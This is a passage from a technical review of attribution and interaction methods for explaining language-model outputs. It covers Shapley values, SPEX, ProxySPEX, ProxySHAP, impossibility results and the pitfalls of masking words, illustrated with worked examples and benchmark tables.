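A masked word is either present or absent. In an additive model, the word's score is the difference between the outputs in those two states. There is no third state in which the model could behave unexpectedly, so the problem in the lending example can't arise with a single word in such a model.

The two sentiment models have equal Shapley values on a two-word input but respond differently when "fails" is deleted, so they can replace A and B in the proof. Shapley values therefore can't guarantee better than guessing about a deletion either, unless something limits the interactions. Leave-one-out measures the effect of each deletion exactly because it runs the direct test once for each feature.

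Many questions about prompts, though, are about replacing one word with another, such as how the model would respond to "Her acting rarely fails to impress." A word could be replaced with thousands of others, but masking compares it only with a blank. Similarly, if a report mentions a debt of $2 billion, masking the figure shows how the risk rating changes without it, but not what the rating would be for a debt of $3 billion. These cases are much closer to the lending example, and Bilodeau and colleagues say their result could extend to discrete features with more than a few values.

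Interaction scores don't help with substitution. For models A, B and C, the value function is 0.1 with income masked and 0.6 with income present. Anything calculated from the value function, including interactions of every order, is therefore the same for all three.

Interaction scores do help with predicting the effect of deletions. The full list of Möbius coefficients reproduces every masked output, so it can be used to answer any question about removing features. A list that stops at pairs may not be enough. In the film example, the Shapley-Taylor scores were 0, 0 and 1 for the three sentences and 2 for each pair. A second model with exactly those effects and no three-way interaction would have the same scores, but removing sentence B would leave its output at 3 instead of 1. Sarpong and Commey point out that the Shapley-Taylor index becomes the ordinary Shapley value when the maximum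 order is one, so the theorem applies to it directly at that order.

Attribution can still be useful in practice. The theorem concerns what a method can guarantee over a very rich class of models, and scores may be more reliable for the language models people use and the questions they ask. Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked their additive scores against random deletions and found that the scores ranked the outcomes well. The theorem also doesn't apply to using Shapley values to divide credit for a rating among headings, because that doesn't involve predicting the effect of a change. But an analyst who wants to predict the effect of a change has to show that the scores work for that model and that kind of change.

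### How simple a model has to be

In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) study which assumptions would make scores useful again despite the theorem. They ask how much an explanation narrows down what the model could be. They start with all the functions the model might be and keep those that make the observed prediction. Of these, they then keep only the ones that would have received the same explanation.

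They call the explanation informative if the set of functions that remains is less complex than the original set. They measure this with Rademacher complexity, which is roughly how well a set of functions can fit random noise. Ruling out a few functions isn't enough, because if the remaining ones can still fit almost anything, the user has learned little about the model.

By this standard, SHAP is informative about shallow decision trees and gradients are informative about differentiable functions with small slopes and curvatures, but neither method is informative about its wider class of models in general. In the lending example, suppose we knew that the approval probability never changes by more than 0.02 per thousand dollars. That would rule out B, C and D, where it changes by 0.04 per thousand dollars near the applicant's income.

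The paper also shows a limit of direct tests. A counterfactual explanation gives a changed input on which the model's decision would be different. Günther and colleagues prove that these explanations, too, are uninformative about differentiable functions unless there is a limit on how fast the output can change. Running the lending model at an income of 55 gives the correct output at 55 but, for an arbitrary model, no information about the output at 54.

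Bilodeau and colleagues rely on the same kind of limit in a direct test of their own. They want to know whether the output varies by at least $\varepsilon$ when a feature moves by up to $\delta$, in a model whose output changes by at most $L$ per unit. They try $n$ random values of the feature and answer "varies" only if they see it happen. The test never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

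$$1-\Big(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n$$

If the fraction is 0.01, 300 queries give a sensitivity of about 95%. More queries are needed as the model gets steeper or the effect gets smaller. If the fraction is 0.001, the same sensitivity takes about 3,000 queries, which is easy to run on a small network but can get expensive with a commercial language model.

Günther and colleagues suggest that developers could state such a limit for their model, or provide explanations that hold over a whole region instead of at one point. Without such measures, they doubt that current methods are suitable under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which they use as an example of a legal right to an explanation. Their proofs concern tabular data, and it isn't obvious what a limit on steepness would mean for text, where changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

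### From the model to the world

Scores and direct tests both describe only the model. For example, if credit risks raise a model's risk rating, that doesn't show that credit risks cause banks to fail.

One obstacle is the suppressor variable, which has no statistical association with the quantity a model is meant to predict but helps the model correct another variable. For example, a thermometer might pick up some heat from its own electronics, while a second sensor measures only the electronics. The best estimate of the room's temperature subtracts the second reading, even though that reading is unrelated to the room. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations among the methods that assign importance to such variables. These methods correctly indicate that the model uses the second sensor. But it would be wrong to infer that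 the electronics' heat is connected to the room's temperature, and a direct test of the model would invite the same mistake.

Another obstacle is that many different models can be equally accurate. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, call this the Rashomon effect, a name Leo Breiman introduced in 2001. If two features carry much the same information, one model may rely on the first and another on the second.

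DrakeCaraker's *The Attribution Impossibility* (May 2026) claims a theorem based on this effect, which states that when features are correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete all at once. Here, a ranking is faithful if it agrees with the scores of whichever model it describes, stable if it stays the same when someone retrains the model, and complete if it has no ties (which has nothing to do with scores adding up).

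The proof is short. Suppose one good model scores "revenue" above "profit" and another equally good model does the reverse. A complete ranking has to put one of the two words first. If the ranking is also stable, it puts the same word first for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of the models.

The instability can be large. On a dataset of breast tumours, DrakeCaraker trained a model 50 times and got 24 different lists of the top three features. Rankings were unstable in 68% of the 77 public datasets surveyed. The proposed remedy is to average the scores over many trained models and accept ties between interchangeable features.

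DrakeCaraker lists the paper as submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a machine-learning conference, but not as accepted. A computer has checked the proofs, which is good evidence that the conclusions follow from the assumptions but no evidence that the assumptions fit a particular use. The core result hardly needs checking, since it nearly restates the fact that equally good models can disagree. A separate study, *Signal or noise?*, found such disagreement among networks that classify electrocardiograms. The networks differed only in their random starting point and all performed well, but the correlation between their attribution maps averaged 0.52.

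This result matters to a scientist who wants to learn which features predict a disease, but much less to someone who wants to explain one answer from one language model, because that person doesn't need a ranking that also fits other models. For a fixed model, a ranking can be both faithful and complete. The results of direct tests also apply only to the version tested, so a new release of the model needs new tests.

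### How to run a direct test

Rauba and colleagues found that a model's answer to a request for legal advice depended on a person's name. Suppose a law firm wants to know whether its own model does this. A direct test could go as follows:

1. Name the change and the outcome in advance. For example, does the model recommend settling out of court less often when the client's name is Jamal instead of Greg?
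2. Write pairs of prompts that differ only in the name.
3. Collect several answers to each prompt, because the model may answer the same prompt differently each time.
4. Repeat with paraphrases of the request, other legal disputes and other pairs of names.
5. Report how often the model recommended settling under each name, with a margin of error.

The third step is easy to skip, but without it, random variation can look like an effect. Suppose the model recommends settling 60% of the time, whatever the name is. Two single answers will then disagree with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, so someone who compares one answer per name will see an "effect" in nearly half of all pairs, even though the name makes no difference.

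The fourth step determines how widely the conclusion applies. A thousand answers to one prompt can show that the name matters in that prompt, but not that it matters in legal requests generally. With 50 requests, two names and 20 answers to each version, the firm would collect 2,000 answers. It should calculate the margin of error from the variation between the 50 requests, rather than treat the 2,000 answers as independent cases. Even if 100 independently chosen requests show no change, the true rate could still be around 3%.

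Opposite effects can also cancel out in an average. If the name Jamal makes settlement more likely in employment disputes and less likely in property disputes, the overall rates may be equal. The firm should therefore look at the individual requests before it concludes that names don't matter.

Some of the research on negation already has this form. Yoon and colleagues measured rates of repeated answers for negated questions, which can be interpreted without an interaction index or surrogate. The questions were also complete, though odd, whereas masking would have left gaps. A tester can apply the same procedure to a diagnosis by altering one clinical finding.

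### Asking the model for its reasons

An even easier option with a language model is to ask it why it gave its answer. The explanation will usually be fluent and specific, and it may be correct. But the model generates it the same way it generates any other text, and nothing in that process ensures that the stated reasons are the ones that determined the answer.

Plausibility is a poor guide to whether an explanation is correct, because a model can give a plausible explanation without knowing the cause. In tests by Vitale and colleagues, GPT-5-mini saw only the prompt and another model's answer, yet it scored irrelevant text nearly as low as FeatureSHAP did. A model explaining its own answer could also be working out which reasons would make sense.

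A written explanation is at least easy to turn into a test. Suppose the legal model says that it recommended a settlement because a trial would be expensive. The firm can make the trial cheap, leave everything else alone and see whether the recommendation changes. If it rarely does, the stated reason had little to do with the answer. (If several reasons were each sufficient, the firm would have to change them together.)

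Explanations can also omit reasons, and checking the stated reasons won't reveal the omissions. To find them, the firm has to start with a change that it knows affects the answer, such as using a different client name, and count how often the explanation mentions it. A model could fail this second test every time even if all the reasons it gives are true.

### Where the questions come from

The obvious weakness of direct tests is that someone has to think of the question. It's easy to suspect a client's name, but hardly anyone would have thought to ask whether an image classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag. In a long context, a tester could delete each sentence in turn, but there are thousands of pairs of sentences to try and far more possible rewordings.

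Defenders of attribution can fairly say that the scores are meant to guide such tests. If the copyright tag scores high, researchers can remove it from pictures of horses, add it to pictures of cars, and see what the classifier does. An interaction score can likewise help them choose which two sentences to remove together. For this purpose, scores only have to lead to worthwhile tests more often than random choices would, even if they don't predict the results accurately, because a false lead wastes only a few runs.

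The follow-up should use new prompts. If an analyst calculates hundreds of scores for one prompt and then tests the largest, some of those largest scores will be due to chance or to that prompt's wording. Repeating the test on the same prompt would deal with chance but not with the effect of the wording.

Low scores need more caution than high ones. A word that lowers the rating by 3 in one context and raises it by 3 in another can have a Shapley value of exactly 0, and income had a score of 0 in model D although a small raise had a large effect. An auditor checking for discrimination should therefore test the names directly, even if every name in the prompt scores close to 0.

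## Whether the influential combinations can be found in long prompts

A 100-word text contains 4,950 pairs of words, 161,700 groups of three and 75,287,520 groups of five, so methods that score every group up to a given size soon need too much computing time. When Kang and colleagues tried such methods on film reviews, they could include groups of four only for reviews of up to 15 words, and pairs only for reviews of up to 63.

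In a longer prompt, a search has to skip nearly all of the groups. This can only work if few groups have a sizeable effect (sparsity) and those groups are small. Some methods also need the groups to be nested, so that when a group matters, the smaller groups inside it matter too.

### The Fourier form

SPEX, which Kang and colleagues presented at the ICML conference in 2025, looks for Fourier coefficients instead of Möbius coefficients. The Fourier coefficient of a group $T$ is an average over all the outputs, each with a plus or minus sign:

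$$F(T)=\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{S\subseteq N}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}\,v(S)$$

An output gets a minus sign if its prompt keeps an odd number of the words in $T$. The same signs turn the coefficients back into outputs:

$$v(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq N}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}\,F(T)$$

In the worked example with "never" and "fails", the ratings were 1 with neither word, −2 with "never", −3 with "fails" and 3 with both. That gives four coefficients:

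| Group | Calculation | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| no words | (1 − 2 − 3 + 3) / 4 | −0.25 |
| "never" | (1 + 2 − 3 − 3) / 4 | −0.75 |
| "fails" | (1 − 2 + 3 − 3) / 4 | −0.25 |
| both | (1 + 2 + 3 + 3) / 4 | 2.25 |

The first coefficient is the average rating. Multiplying the next two by −2 gives the Banzhaf values, 1.5 and 0.5, and multiplying the last by 4 gives the interaction, 9.

The square of each coefficient measures how much that group contributes to faithfulness. Leaving out the average, the squares are 0.5625 and 0.0625 for the single words and 5.0625 for the pair. The pair accounts for 89% of their total and the single words for 11%, which is why the best additive fit had an R² of 0.11.

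Kang and colleagues chose the Fourier form because it is less sensitive to noise. A Fourier coefficient is an average, so small errors in the outputs stay small. A Möbius coefficient for five words adds and subtracts 32 outputs, so small errors can build up. An earlier algorithm of theirs searched for Möbius coefficients and failed in practice because of this buildup.

### How SPEX searches

SPEX first gives every word a random label of $b$ zeros and ones. It then makes one mask for each possible string of $b$ zeros and ones. A mask keeps a word if the mask's string and the word's label share a 1 in an odd number of positions. With $b=8$, there are 256 masks. Applying the Fourier formula to the model's outputs on the masked prompts gives 256 numbers, each the sum of many coefficients of the full prompt. The labels determine which coefficients are in each sum.

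In the smallest case, the labels have one digit. Suppose "never" and "fails" both get the label 1. One mask then removes both words and has a rating of 1, while the other keeps both and has a rating of 3. Half the sum of the ratings is 2, which combines the coefficients for no words and for the pair (−0.25 + 2.25). Half the difference, (1 − 3)/2, is −1, which combines the coefficients for the two single words (−0.75 − 0.25).

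To find out which group dominates each sum, SPEX runs the masks again with some words switched, so that a mask keeps them where it used to remove them and the other way round. Switching a word reverses the sign of every coefficient whose group contains that word:

| Masks | First sum | Second sum |
|---|---|---|
| original | 2 | −1 |
| "never" switched | −2.5 | 0.5 |
| "fails" switched | −2.5 | −0.5 |

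The first sum changes sign when either word is switched, so its largest coefficient belongs to "never" and "fails" together. The second changes sign only when "never" is switched, so its largest coefficient belongs to "never" alone. Both answers are right, but with two words the procedure saves no work because it uses all four versions of the sentence. The same procedure also works on a prompt with $2^{100}$ versions.

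Switching 100 words one at a time would take 100 extra sets of masks. SPEX uses 40 because it switches many words at once, in patterns taken from a BCH code, a type of code designed to recover a message when some of its bits arrive wrong. The pattern of sign changes identifies which words are in a group. Decoding is guaranteed to succeed if the number of words in the group plus the number of misread signs is at most five. SPEX can therefore identify a pair even if three of the 40 signs are wrong, but it is guaranteed to identify a group of five only if all 40 are right.

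Sometimes two large coefficients land in the same sum and their sign patterns interfere. SPEX therefore uses three independent sets of labels, since two coefficients that share a sum under one set will probably be separate under another. After identifying a coefficient, SPEX subtracts it from the sums that contain it under all three sets. A sum that held two large coefficients may now hold only one, which SPEX can then identify. It repeats this process, known as message passing, until it can't decode any more sums.

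For 100 words and $b=8$, the total is 3 × 256 × 41 = 31,488 runs of the model, where 41 counts the original set of masks plus the 40 switched ones. Butler and colleagues give a figure of about 20,000. The number of runs grows slowly with length, to about 43,000 for prompts of 1,000 to 2,000 words. Reducing $b$ to 6 or 4 cuts the runs for 100 words to 7,872 or 1,968, but spreads the coefficients over fewer sums.

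### How well SPEX predicts the model

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on 160 film reviews of 8 to about 2,000 words, rated by DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019. They also tested it on 100 prompts from HotpotQA, with sentences as features, and 100 from DROP, with words as features. DROP questions require counting, adding or sorting facts in a paragraph. Both sets of questions used a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. The table shows average R² for some of the lengths. The "additive fit" is the better of LIME and Banzhaf values, and the "exhaustive index" is the best of the methods that scored every group up to a maximum size.

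| Prompts | SPEX | Additive fit | Exhaustive index | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 | −0.25 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | too slow | −17.31 |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 sentences | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | too slow | −0.31 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 | −0.07 |
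| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.48 | too slow | −0.23 |

SPEX beat the additive fits at every length, though its lead on film reviews shrank from 0.21 at 64–127 words to 0.12 above 1,000 words. (The leads on Kang and colleagues' conference poster are slightly smaller, falling from 0.19 to 0.09.) Where the exhaustive methods could run, the best of them did about as well as SPEX and sometimes better, so the benefit of SPEX's search is that it works on long prompts.

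For the longest reviews, SPEX described the model's behaviour with an average of 82 coefficients, far fewer than the number of words. This count alone is weak evidence of sparsity, because a search with 256 sums per set of labels can't recover many thousands of coefficients even if they exist. The R² is better evidence, because it shows that the surrogate predicted 71% of the variation with so few coefficients. Sparsity therefore holds for a large part of this model's behaviour. The other 29% could come from many small effects or from large ones that SPEX missed. On DROP, nearly half of the variation is unexplained.

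In HotpotQA, people have marked the sentences needed to answer each question, so the groups can also be checked against those marks. In one prompt of 128 sentences, the strongest group of three was the three marked sentences. On prompts short enough for a comparison, SPEX's top ten groups matched the marked sentences better than third-order Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf did, by 6 to 9 percentage points. However, the marks show what a person needs to answer the question, and a model may use something else.

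### The trolley problem

The most persuasive example of a group found this way involves a modified trolley problem. In the usual version, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and pulling a lever would divert it towards one person. In Kang and colleagues' version, the trolley is heading away from the five people. The reader is standing near a lever that can switch the trolley's direction, and might strain a muscle by pulling it without stretching first. The model then has to say whether the statement "You should not pull the lever" is true or false.

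The correct answer is obviously true, but GPT-4o mini chose false 92.1% of the time. To find out why, Kang and colleagues masked words in the story and used the log-probability of "True" minus that of "False" as $v$.

SHAP gave the most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley", and its scores suggested that the last sentence, about stretching, helped the model. SPEX found a strong negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley". These words are typical of the original puzzle, so Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have overfitted to it.

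In a later blog post, Butler and colleagues report that replacing "trolley" with a synonym such as "tram" or "streetcar" had little effect on the answer, but replacing all four words with synonyms reduced the failure rate to nearly zero.

This is good evidence that SPEX found something real. The story's 47 words form 178,365 possible groups of four, so a lucky guess is unlikely, and the test used ordinary sentences without gaps. The evidence would be stronger with two comparisons that the post doesn't report. Replacing only "pulling" and "lever" would show whether two words were enough, and replacing four other words would show whether any rewording of that size has the same effect.

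The explanation doesn't apply to every model that fails the puzzle. Llama 3.2 3B answered correctly in 11.8% of 1,000 attempts. For this model, "pulling" and "lever" had the most negative SHAP scores. SPEX attributed negative effects to many words in the last sentence and found a large interaction among "you", "haven't" and "yet". As SPEX suggested, deleting that sentence raised accuracy, but only to 20.8%.

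### Using decision trees instead

Tens of thousands of runs for one explanation is too many for a large model. ProxySPEX reduces the number by training a cheaper model to imitate the language model on masked versions of the prompt, then analysing the imitation. Butler and colleagues use these steps:

1. Mask the prompt at random and record the language model's output each time.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to the results.
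3. Calculate the Fourier coefficients of the trees and keep the largest, usually about 200.
4. Re-estimate those coefficients by regression on the recorded outputs, if that improves predictions on masks left out of the fit.

A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a mask keeps "never", with a predicted value at the end of each path. Gradient boosting fits many trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it.

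The third step is an exact calculation and needs no more runs of the language model. Take a tree that splits first on "never", then on "fails", and ends with the four ratings from the worked example. The branch without "never" ends in 1 and −3, so its average is −1 and its coefficient for "fails" is (1 + 3)/2 = 2. The branch with "never" ends in −2 and 3, so its average is 0.5 and its coefficient for "fails" is (−2 − 3)/2 = −2.5.

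ProxySPEX combines the branches by averaging their coefficients, which gives −0.25 for both no words and "fails". For the groups that include "never", it takes half the difference between the branches: (−1 − 0.5)/2 = −0.75 for "never" alone and (2 + 2.5)/2 = 2.25 for the pair. These are the same four coefficients as before. ProxySPEX applies the same rule at every split of a larger tree and adds the coefficients from all the trees.

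Butler and colleagues tested the method on 20 film reviews and 50 DROP paragraphs, each 256 to 512 words long; 50 HotpotQA prompts of 64 to 128 sentences; and 50 images with captions. DistilBERT rated the reviews, and CLIP matched the captions to the images. For the two question-answering tasks, the paper's main text lists Llama models with 8 billion parameters, but the appendix lists one with 3 billion.

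On average, ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than an additive model fitted with LASSO, depending on the number of runs. It kept gaining faithfulness with more runs after the additive model had stopped improving. On the reviews and captioned images, ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many runs as SPEX to be equally faithful. The speedup was smaller, about threefold for DistilBERT and fivefold for CLIP.

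These tests used at most $8n\log_2 n$ runs, about 5,300 for 100 features, and SPEX was often worse than the additive model. Kang and colleagues had reported that SPEX often beat additive models even with few runs, so its advantage in that setting seems to depend on the task and the comparison. Someone limited to a few hundred runs has little reason to use SPEX, and ContextCite's 32 runs are far fewer than any number tested here.

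### Exact interactions and a correction that can hurt

ProxySHAP, which Thies and colleagues published in May 2026, also fits boosted trees to masked outputs. It calculates the interaction indices directly rather than through Fourier coefficients, whose number can grow exponentially with tree depth.

The calculation adds up the contributions from the tree's end points, called leaves. A mask reaches a leaf if it keeps certain words and removes certain others. In the worked example, masks that keep "never" and remove "fails" reach a leaf with the value −2, which contributes +2 to the pair's interaction. The other three leaves contribute 1, 3 and 3, which brings the total to 9. Two words that never appear on the same path through any tree have no interaction, so the method can skip most groups.

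The result is exact for the trees, but the trees may only approximate the language model. Thies and colleagues can correct for this because the indices are linear, so the index for the model equals the index for the trees plus the index for the difference between the model and the trees. If the trees had an interaction of 7 for "never fails", the difference would have an interaction of 2, and adding the two would recover the model's 9.

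In a long prompt, the second part has to be estimated from the sampled masks, and the estimate can be noisier than the error it is meant to fix. Thies and colleagues prove that for Shapley interactions among $k$ features, with $k$ at least two, the variance of the correction is at most proportional to

$$\frac{n^{k-1}}{m}$$

where $n$ is the number of features and $m$ the number of masks. With 100 features and 10,000 masks, this ratio is 0.01 for pairs and 1 for groups of three. They recommend the correction for prompts with fewer than 30 features, or when $m$ is far larger than $n^{k-1}$. In their experiments with medium-sized inputs, that happened only above 10,000 masks.

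Thies and colleagues tested ProxySHAP on 54 datasets and found lower error than ProxySPEX and another leading method, often by orders of magnitude. Unlike R², this error compares the interaction scores themselves with exact scores, but exact scores are available only for inputs with up to 25 features or for models with a special structure, such as decision trees. Many of the datasets are tables, and the model being explained on them was often a set of boosted trees. Another set of trees can imitate such a model more easily than it can imitate a language model. They acknowledge this and report that the advantage persisted for other kinds of model, including language models.

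The closest test to a long prompt used CLIP on 200 captioned images, each with about 60 to 72 features. No exact scores exist for these, so the test removed and restored features in order of importance and measured the effect on the output. ProxySHAP without the correction gave the best results for its computing time. Adding the correction took about ten times as long and didn't improve the results.

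The language models in all of this work are small or old by 2026 standards. The open models in the SPEX and ProxySPEX tests have at most 8 billion parameters, and GPT-4o mini appears only in the trolley example. Larger models may combine more parts of a prompt, so it is an open question whether they have equally few important interactions.

### When the important groups are many or large

Kang and colleagues say that SPEX can fail without sparsity. If a thousand coefficients are about equally large and are spread over 256 sums, each sum contains about four of them. Their sign patterns then interfere in nearly every sum, and SPEX decodes very little. The user could notice this failure, because a surrogate missing most of its terms poorly predicts the model's output on new masks.

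Even the simple rule that any one of ten risk headings is enough for a rating of 10 has 1,023 non-zero Fourier coefficients besides the average, so it is no shorter in this form than in Möbius coefficients. A decision tree could represent the same rule with 11 leaves by checking the headings one at a time. Sparsity therefore depends partly on how the interactions are written.

Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, use two kinds of interaction. One has an effect when all the words in a group are present, and the other when at least one is. They report that 50 to 150 interactions per prompt are usually enough to match a model's outputs closely. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* uses the same approach and reports that the largest 3% to 5% of interactions reproduced the outputs with little error. A 13-word question has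 16,384 possible interactions of the two kinds, so 3% is still about 490. Both studies compare their results with the outputs on every possible mask, which is feasible only with a small number of features, so they can't establish that long prompts also have few influential interactions.

Random masks can also miss large groups. If ten words matter only when all of them are present, a mask that keeps each word half the time will keep the whole group once in 1,024 tries. Among 5,000 masks, about five would show the effect, even if it is important to the answer on the full prompt. The finding that influential groups are usually small therefore depends partly on how researchers choose masks. ProxySHAP is equally likely to keep any number of words, so about one in eleven of its masks keeps all ten.

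### Groups whose members do nothing separately

A tree is built greedily, by adding whichever question improves its predictions most at that step. This can fail on a double negative. Suppose "never" and "fails" appear together, separately or not at all, and all four combinations are equally common. A model gives a rating of 3 when both words or neither are present, and −3 when only one is. The average rating is then 0 with or without "never", and the same is true of "fails". A question about either word alone therefore doesn't improve the predictions, although asking about both would predict every rating perfectly.

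In a two-word example, the tree might split on one of the words by chance and find the effect at the next split. In a 300-word review, this is much less likely. Butler and colleagues confirmed the weakness by showing that the trees did poorly on artificial data built from ten random groups of five, in which no smaller group had any effect on average. SPEX does not rely on smaller groups having an effect, because it identifies a group's members directly from the sign changes.

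Language models may rarely behave like this. In the worked example, the ratings aren't balanced, so "never" and "fails" have small coefficients of their own. To test how common nesting is, Butler and colleagues took 20 samples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task and ran SPEX until its R² was above 0.9. They then took the groups with the largest coefficients and removed one member at a time. On average, more than 80% of the resulting smaller groups also had coefficients among the largest.

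The result is less informative about the model than it sounds, because the Fourier form creates some of the nesting. In the example about the film director's birthplace, sentence A has no effect by itself, and neither do A and B together. Yet all eight Fourier coefficients are non-zero:

| Group | none | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 1.25 | −0.75 | −0.75 | −1.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.75 |

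A model that needs all three facts would score 100% on the nesting test, so the 80% does not show that parts of an important group usually matter by themselves. The nesting does mean that the trees in ProxySPEX can find such a group. Restoring A raises the output on average, since B and C are sometimes both present, and that is enough for a tree to split on A. Trees have trouble only when a word's effects cancel out across the sampled masks, which is a narrower condition than having no effect alone.

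The test also used only DistilBERT and CLIP, neither of which generates text, and it could count only the groups SPEX had found. For a prompt with several negations, where near-cancellation is plausible, it would make sense to run SPEX as well or test the suspected pairs directly.

### The same prompt in another model or another format

Even a correctly identified group may be specific to one model. Lou and colleagues gave the same prompts to pairs of open models, including versions of Llama and Qwen with 7 to 15 billion parameters, and compared the interactions that contributed to predicting the same next token. They counted an interaction as shared if it appeared in both models with the same sign.

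Shared interactions usually involved fewer words and were more common among the more advanced models. Interactions that only one model used had positive and negative effects of similar size, which tended to cancel out, so the shared interactions accounted for most of the score on the intact prompt. Lou and colleagues suggest that the unshared interactions resemble noise.

That may be too dismissive, because two opposite effects cancel only while both groups are intact, and deleting a word from one group can expose the other group's effect. Predicting how a particular model responds to an edit therefore still requires knowing both groups. But a small group that several models share is a better candidate for a general explanation than a large group found in one.

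Small changes in formatting can also alter the interactions. The study of prompt sensitivity tested 50 open models on multiple-choice questions, making minor changes only to the text around the question and options, such as writing "ANSWERS" instead of "Answers". In one example, the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" changed only from 0.62 to 0.61, while the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

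*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* counts an interaction as stable if it keeps its sign and stays between half and twice its original size when the prompt's format changes. When the new format altered the model's answer, only 2.7% to 6.8% of the sizeable interactions were stable, and about half reversed their sign. Most were unstable even when the answer stayed the same. Larger models and models trained to follow instructions were less sensitive, and worked examples in the prompt also reduced sensitivity. These improvements mainly affected interactions within small groups, which were already the most stable.

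Some of the instability of large groups comes from how their scores are calculated. The score of a four-word group adds and subtracts 16 outputs, so if each output shifts by 0.05, the score can shift by as much as 0.8. Kang and colleagues preferred Fourier coefficients because of this same build-up of errors. The study therefore doesn't establish that a model reasons in a completely different way when a heading is in capitals. Even so, an analyst who finds an influential group of four or five words should repeat the search on a reformatted prompt before relying on it.

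## Whether masking words gives a fair measurement

If each word of a 100-word review has a 50% chance of being masked, about 96% of the masked versions keep between 40 and 60 words, and fewer than one in a quadrillion keep 90 or more. Scores calculated from these versions, for single words or for groups, mostly measure how the model responds to text with about half its words masked. They explain the model's answer to the original prompt only if it processes masked and unmasked text in the same way.

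### What the model reads

With three words blanked out, the acting sentence might become "Her ____ never ____ to ____". No reviewer writes like this, but the model still returns a rating. If the garbled reviews in its training data came mostly from angry customers, the model might rate any text full of gaps as negative. Blanking out "to" as well and then restoring it would raise the rating because the text looks less garbled, so "to" would get a positive score unrelated to its meaning.

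Researchers call text with masked words out of distribution, meaning it is unlike the data the model learned from. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) treats masking as valid only if the model saw masked text during training, which most language models did not. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that unnatural wording can also trigger a refusal. If removing a word makes a chatbot refuse, the original answer becomes very improbable and the word looks essential.

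Masking disrupts the text less with larger features, such as sentences. If ContextCite removes half of the sentences from a set of articles, the rest is mostly readable, although an occasional "she" no longer has a name to refer to.

### Three ways to remove a word

One can delete a word, put a blank in its place or substitute a more neutral word. Suppose a model gives the full acting sentence a rating of 3 and rates three versions without "never" like this:

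| Version | Rating (invented) | Leave-one-out score of "never" |
|---|---|---|
| Her acting fails to impress | −4 | 7 |
| Her acting ____ fails to impress | −3 | 6 |
| Her acting sometimes fails to impress | −1 | 4 |

All three scores are correct, but each compares the original with a different sentence. Researchers have no standard filler for masked words. *DMDIntel* (2026), for example, tests its attribution method by replacing words with whitespace.

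Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, measured how much the choice between deleting and replacing tokens matters for seven language models on four classification tasks. They kept the highest-scoring 20% of tokens and either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other texts. They then did the same with 50 random sets of tokens of the same size. An explanation's win rate is the share of these random sets that preserve the prediction less well than the highest-scoring tokens do.

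In one illustration, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive, and an empty text 0.50. Keeping only "gorgeous seductive" gives 0.72, which preserves 79% of the difference. Adding filler words to make "gorgeous a seductive an" lowers the probability to 0.61, which preserves only 39%. The win rate drops from 92% to 68%.

The largest gap came from Llama 3.2 on the task of judging whether one sentence implies another. Scores based on attention weights had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement, which is worse than random. Scores based on gradients had a win rate of about 84% with either procedure, so the choice of procedure changes which method looks better.

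Most gaps were much smaller, with a median of 1.7 percentage points on short texts. Switching procedures moved 5 of the 28 attention results across the 55% threshold that Basu and Chakraborty use for positive evidence. On long film reviews, most models had higher win rates with replacement than with deletion, probably because deleting four fifths of a long review leaves little normal text.

### Removing a "not"

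Deleting "not" from "The contract does not renew automatically" gives "The contract does renew automatically", which is slightly emphatic but still a good sentence. The deletion leaves no gap that could distort the model's output. However, it reverses the information about renewal rather than removing it.

A leave-one-out score for "not" therefore measures the difference between a claim and its denial, which is probably larger than the effect of knowing about the renewal terms. For example, a model might rate the contract's risk at 2 with the original sentence, 8 with the opposite sentence and 4 with no sentence about renewal. Deleting "not" would then change the rating by 6, while deleting the whole sentence would change it by 2.

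A neutral substitute for "not" is hard to find, because removing the word reverses the sentence's claim. "May or may not renew" is closer to neutral, but it adds uncertainty that the original didn't express. The problem also affects interactions, because measuring the interaction of "not" and "renew" requires four versions of the sentence, and the two that contain "renew" make opposite claims.

### Testing the scores by removing words

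Many tests of attribution methods also remove words. Sarpong and Commey describe the two most common. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the model's output when the top-scoring features are removed, and sufficiency is the fall when only those features are kept. Good scores should give high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

A large fall is weak evidence without a comparison, because removing almost anything can damage a text. Basu and Chakraborty tested this on 120 combinations of model, task and measure, using steps of the models' written reasoning as the features. The raw test and the comparison with random sets disagreed in 44% of cases, and in 92% of those disagreements only the raw test favoured the explanation. For example, removing the highest-scoring steps from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's reasoning about film reviews gave a comprehensiveness of 0.86, but the win rate against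 random steps was only 20%.

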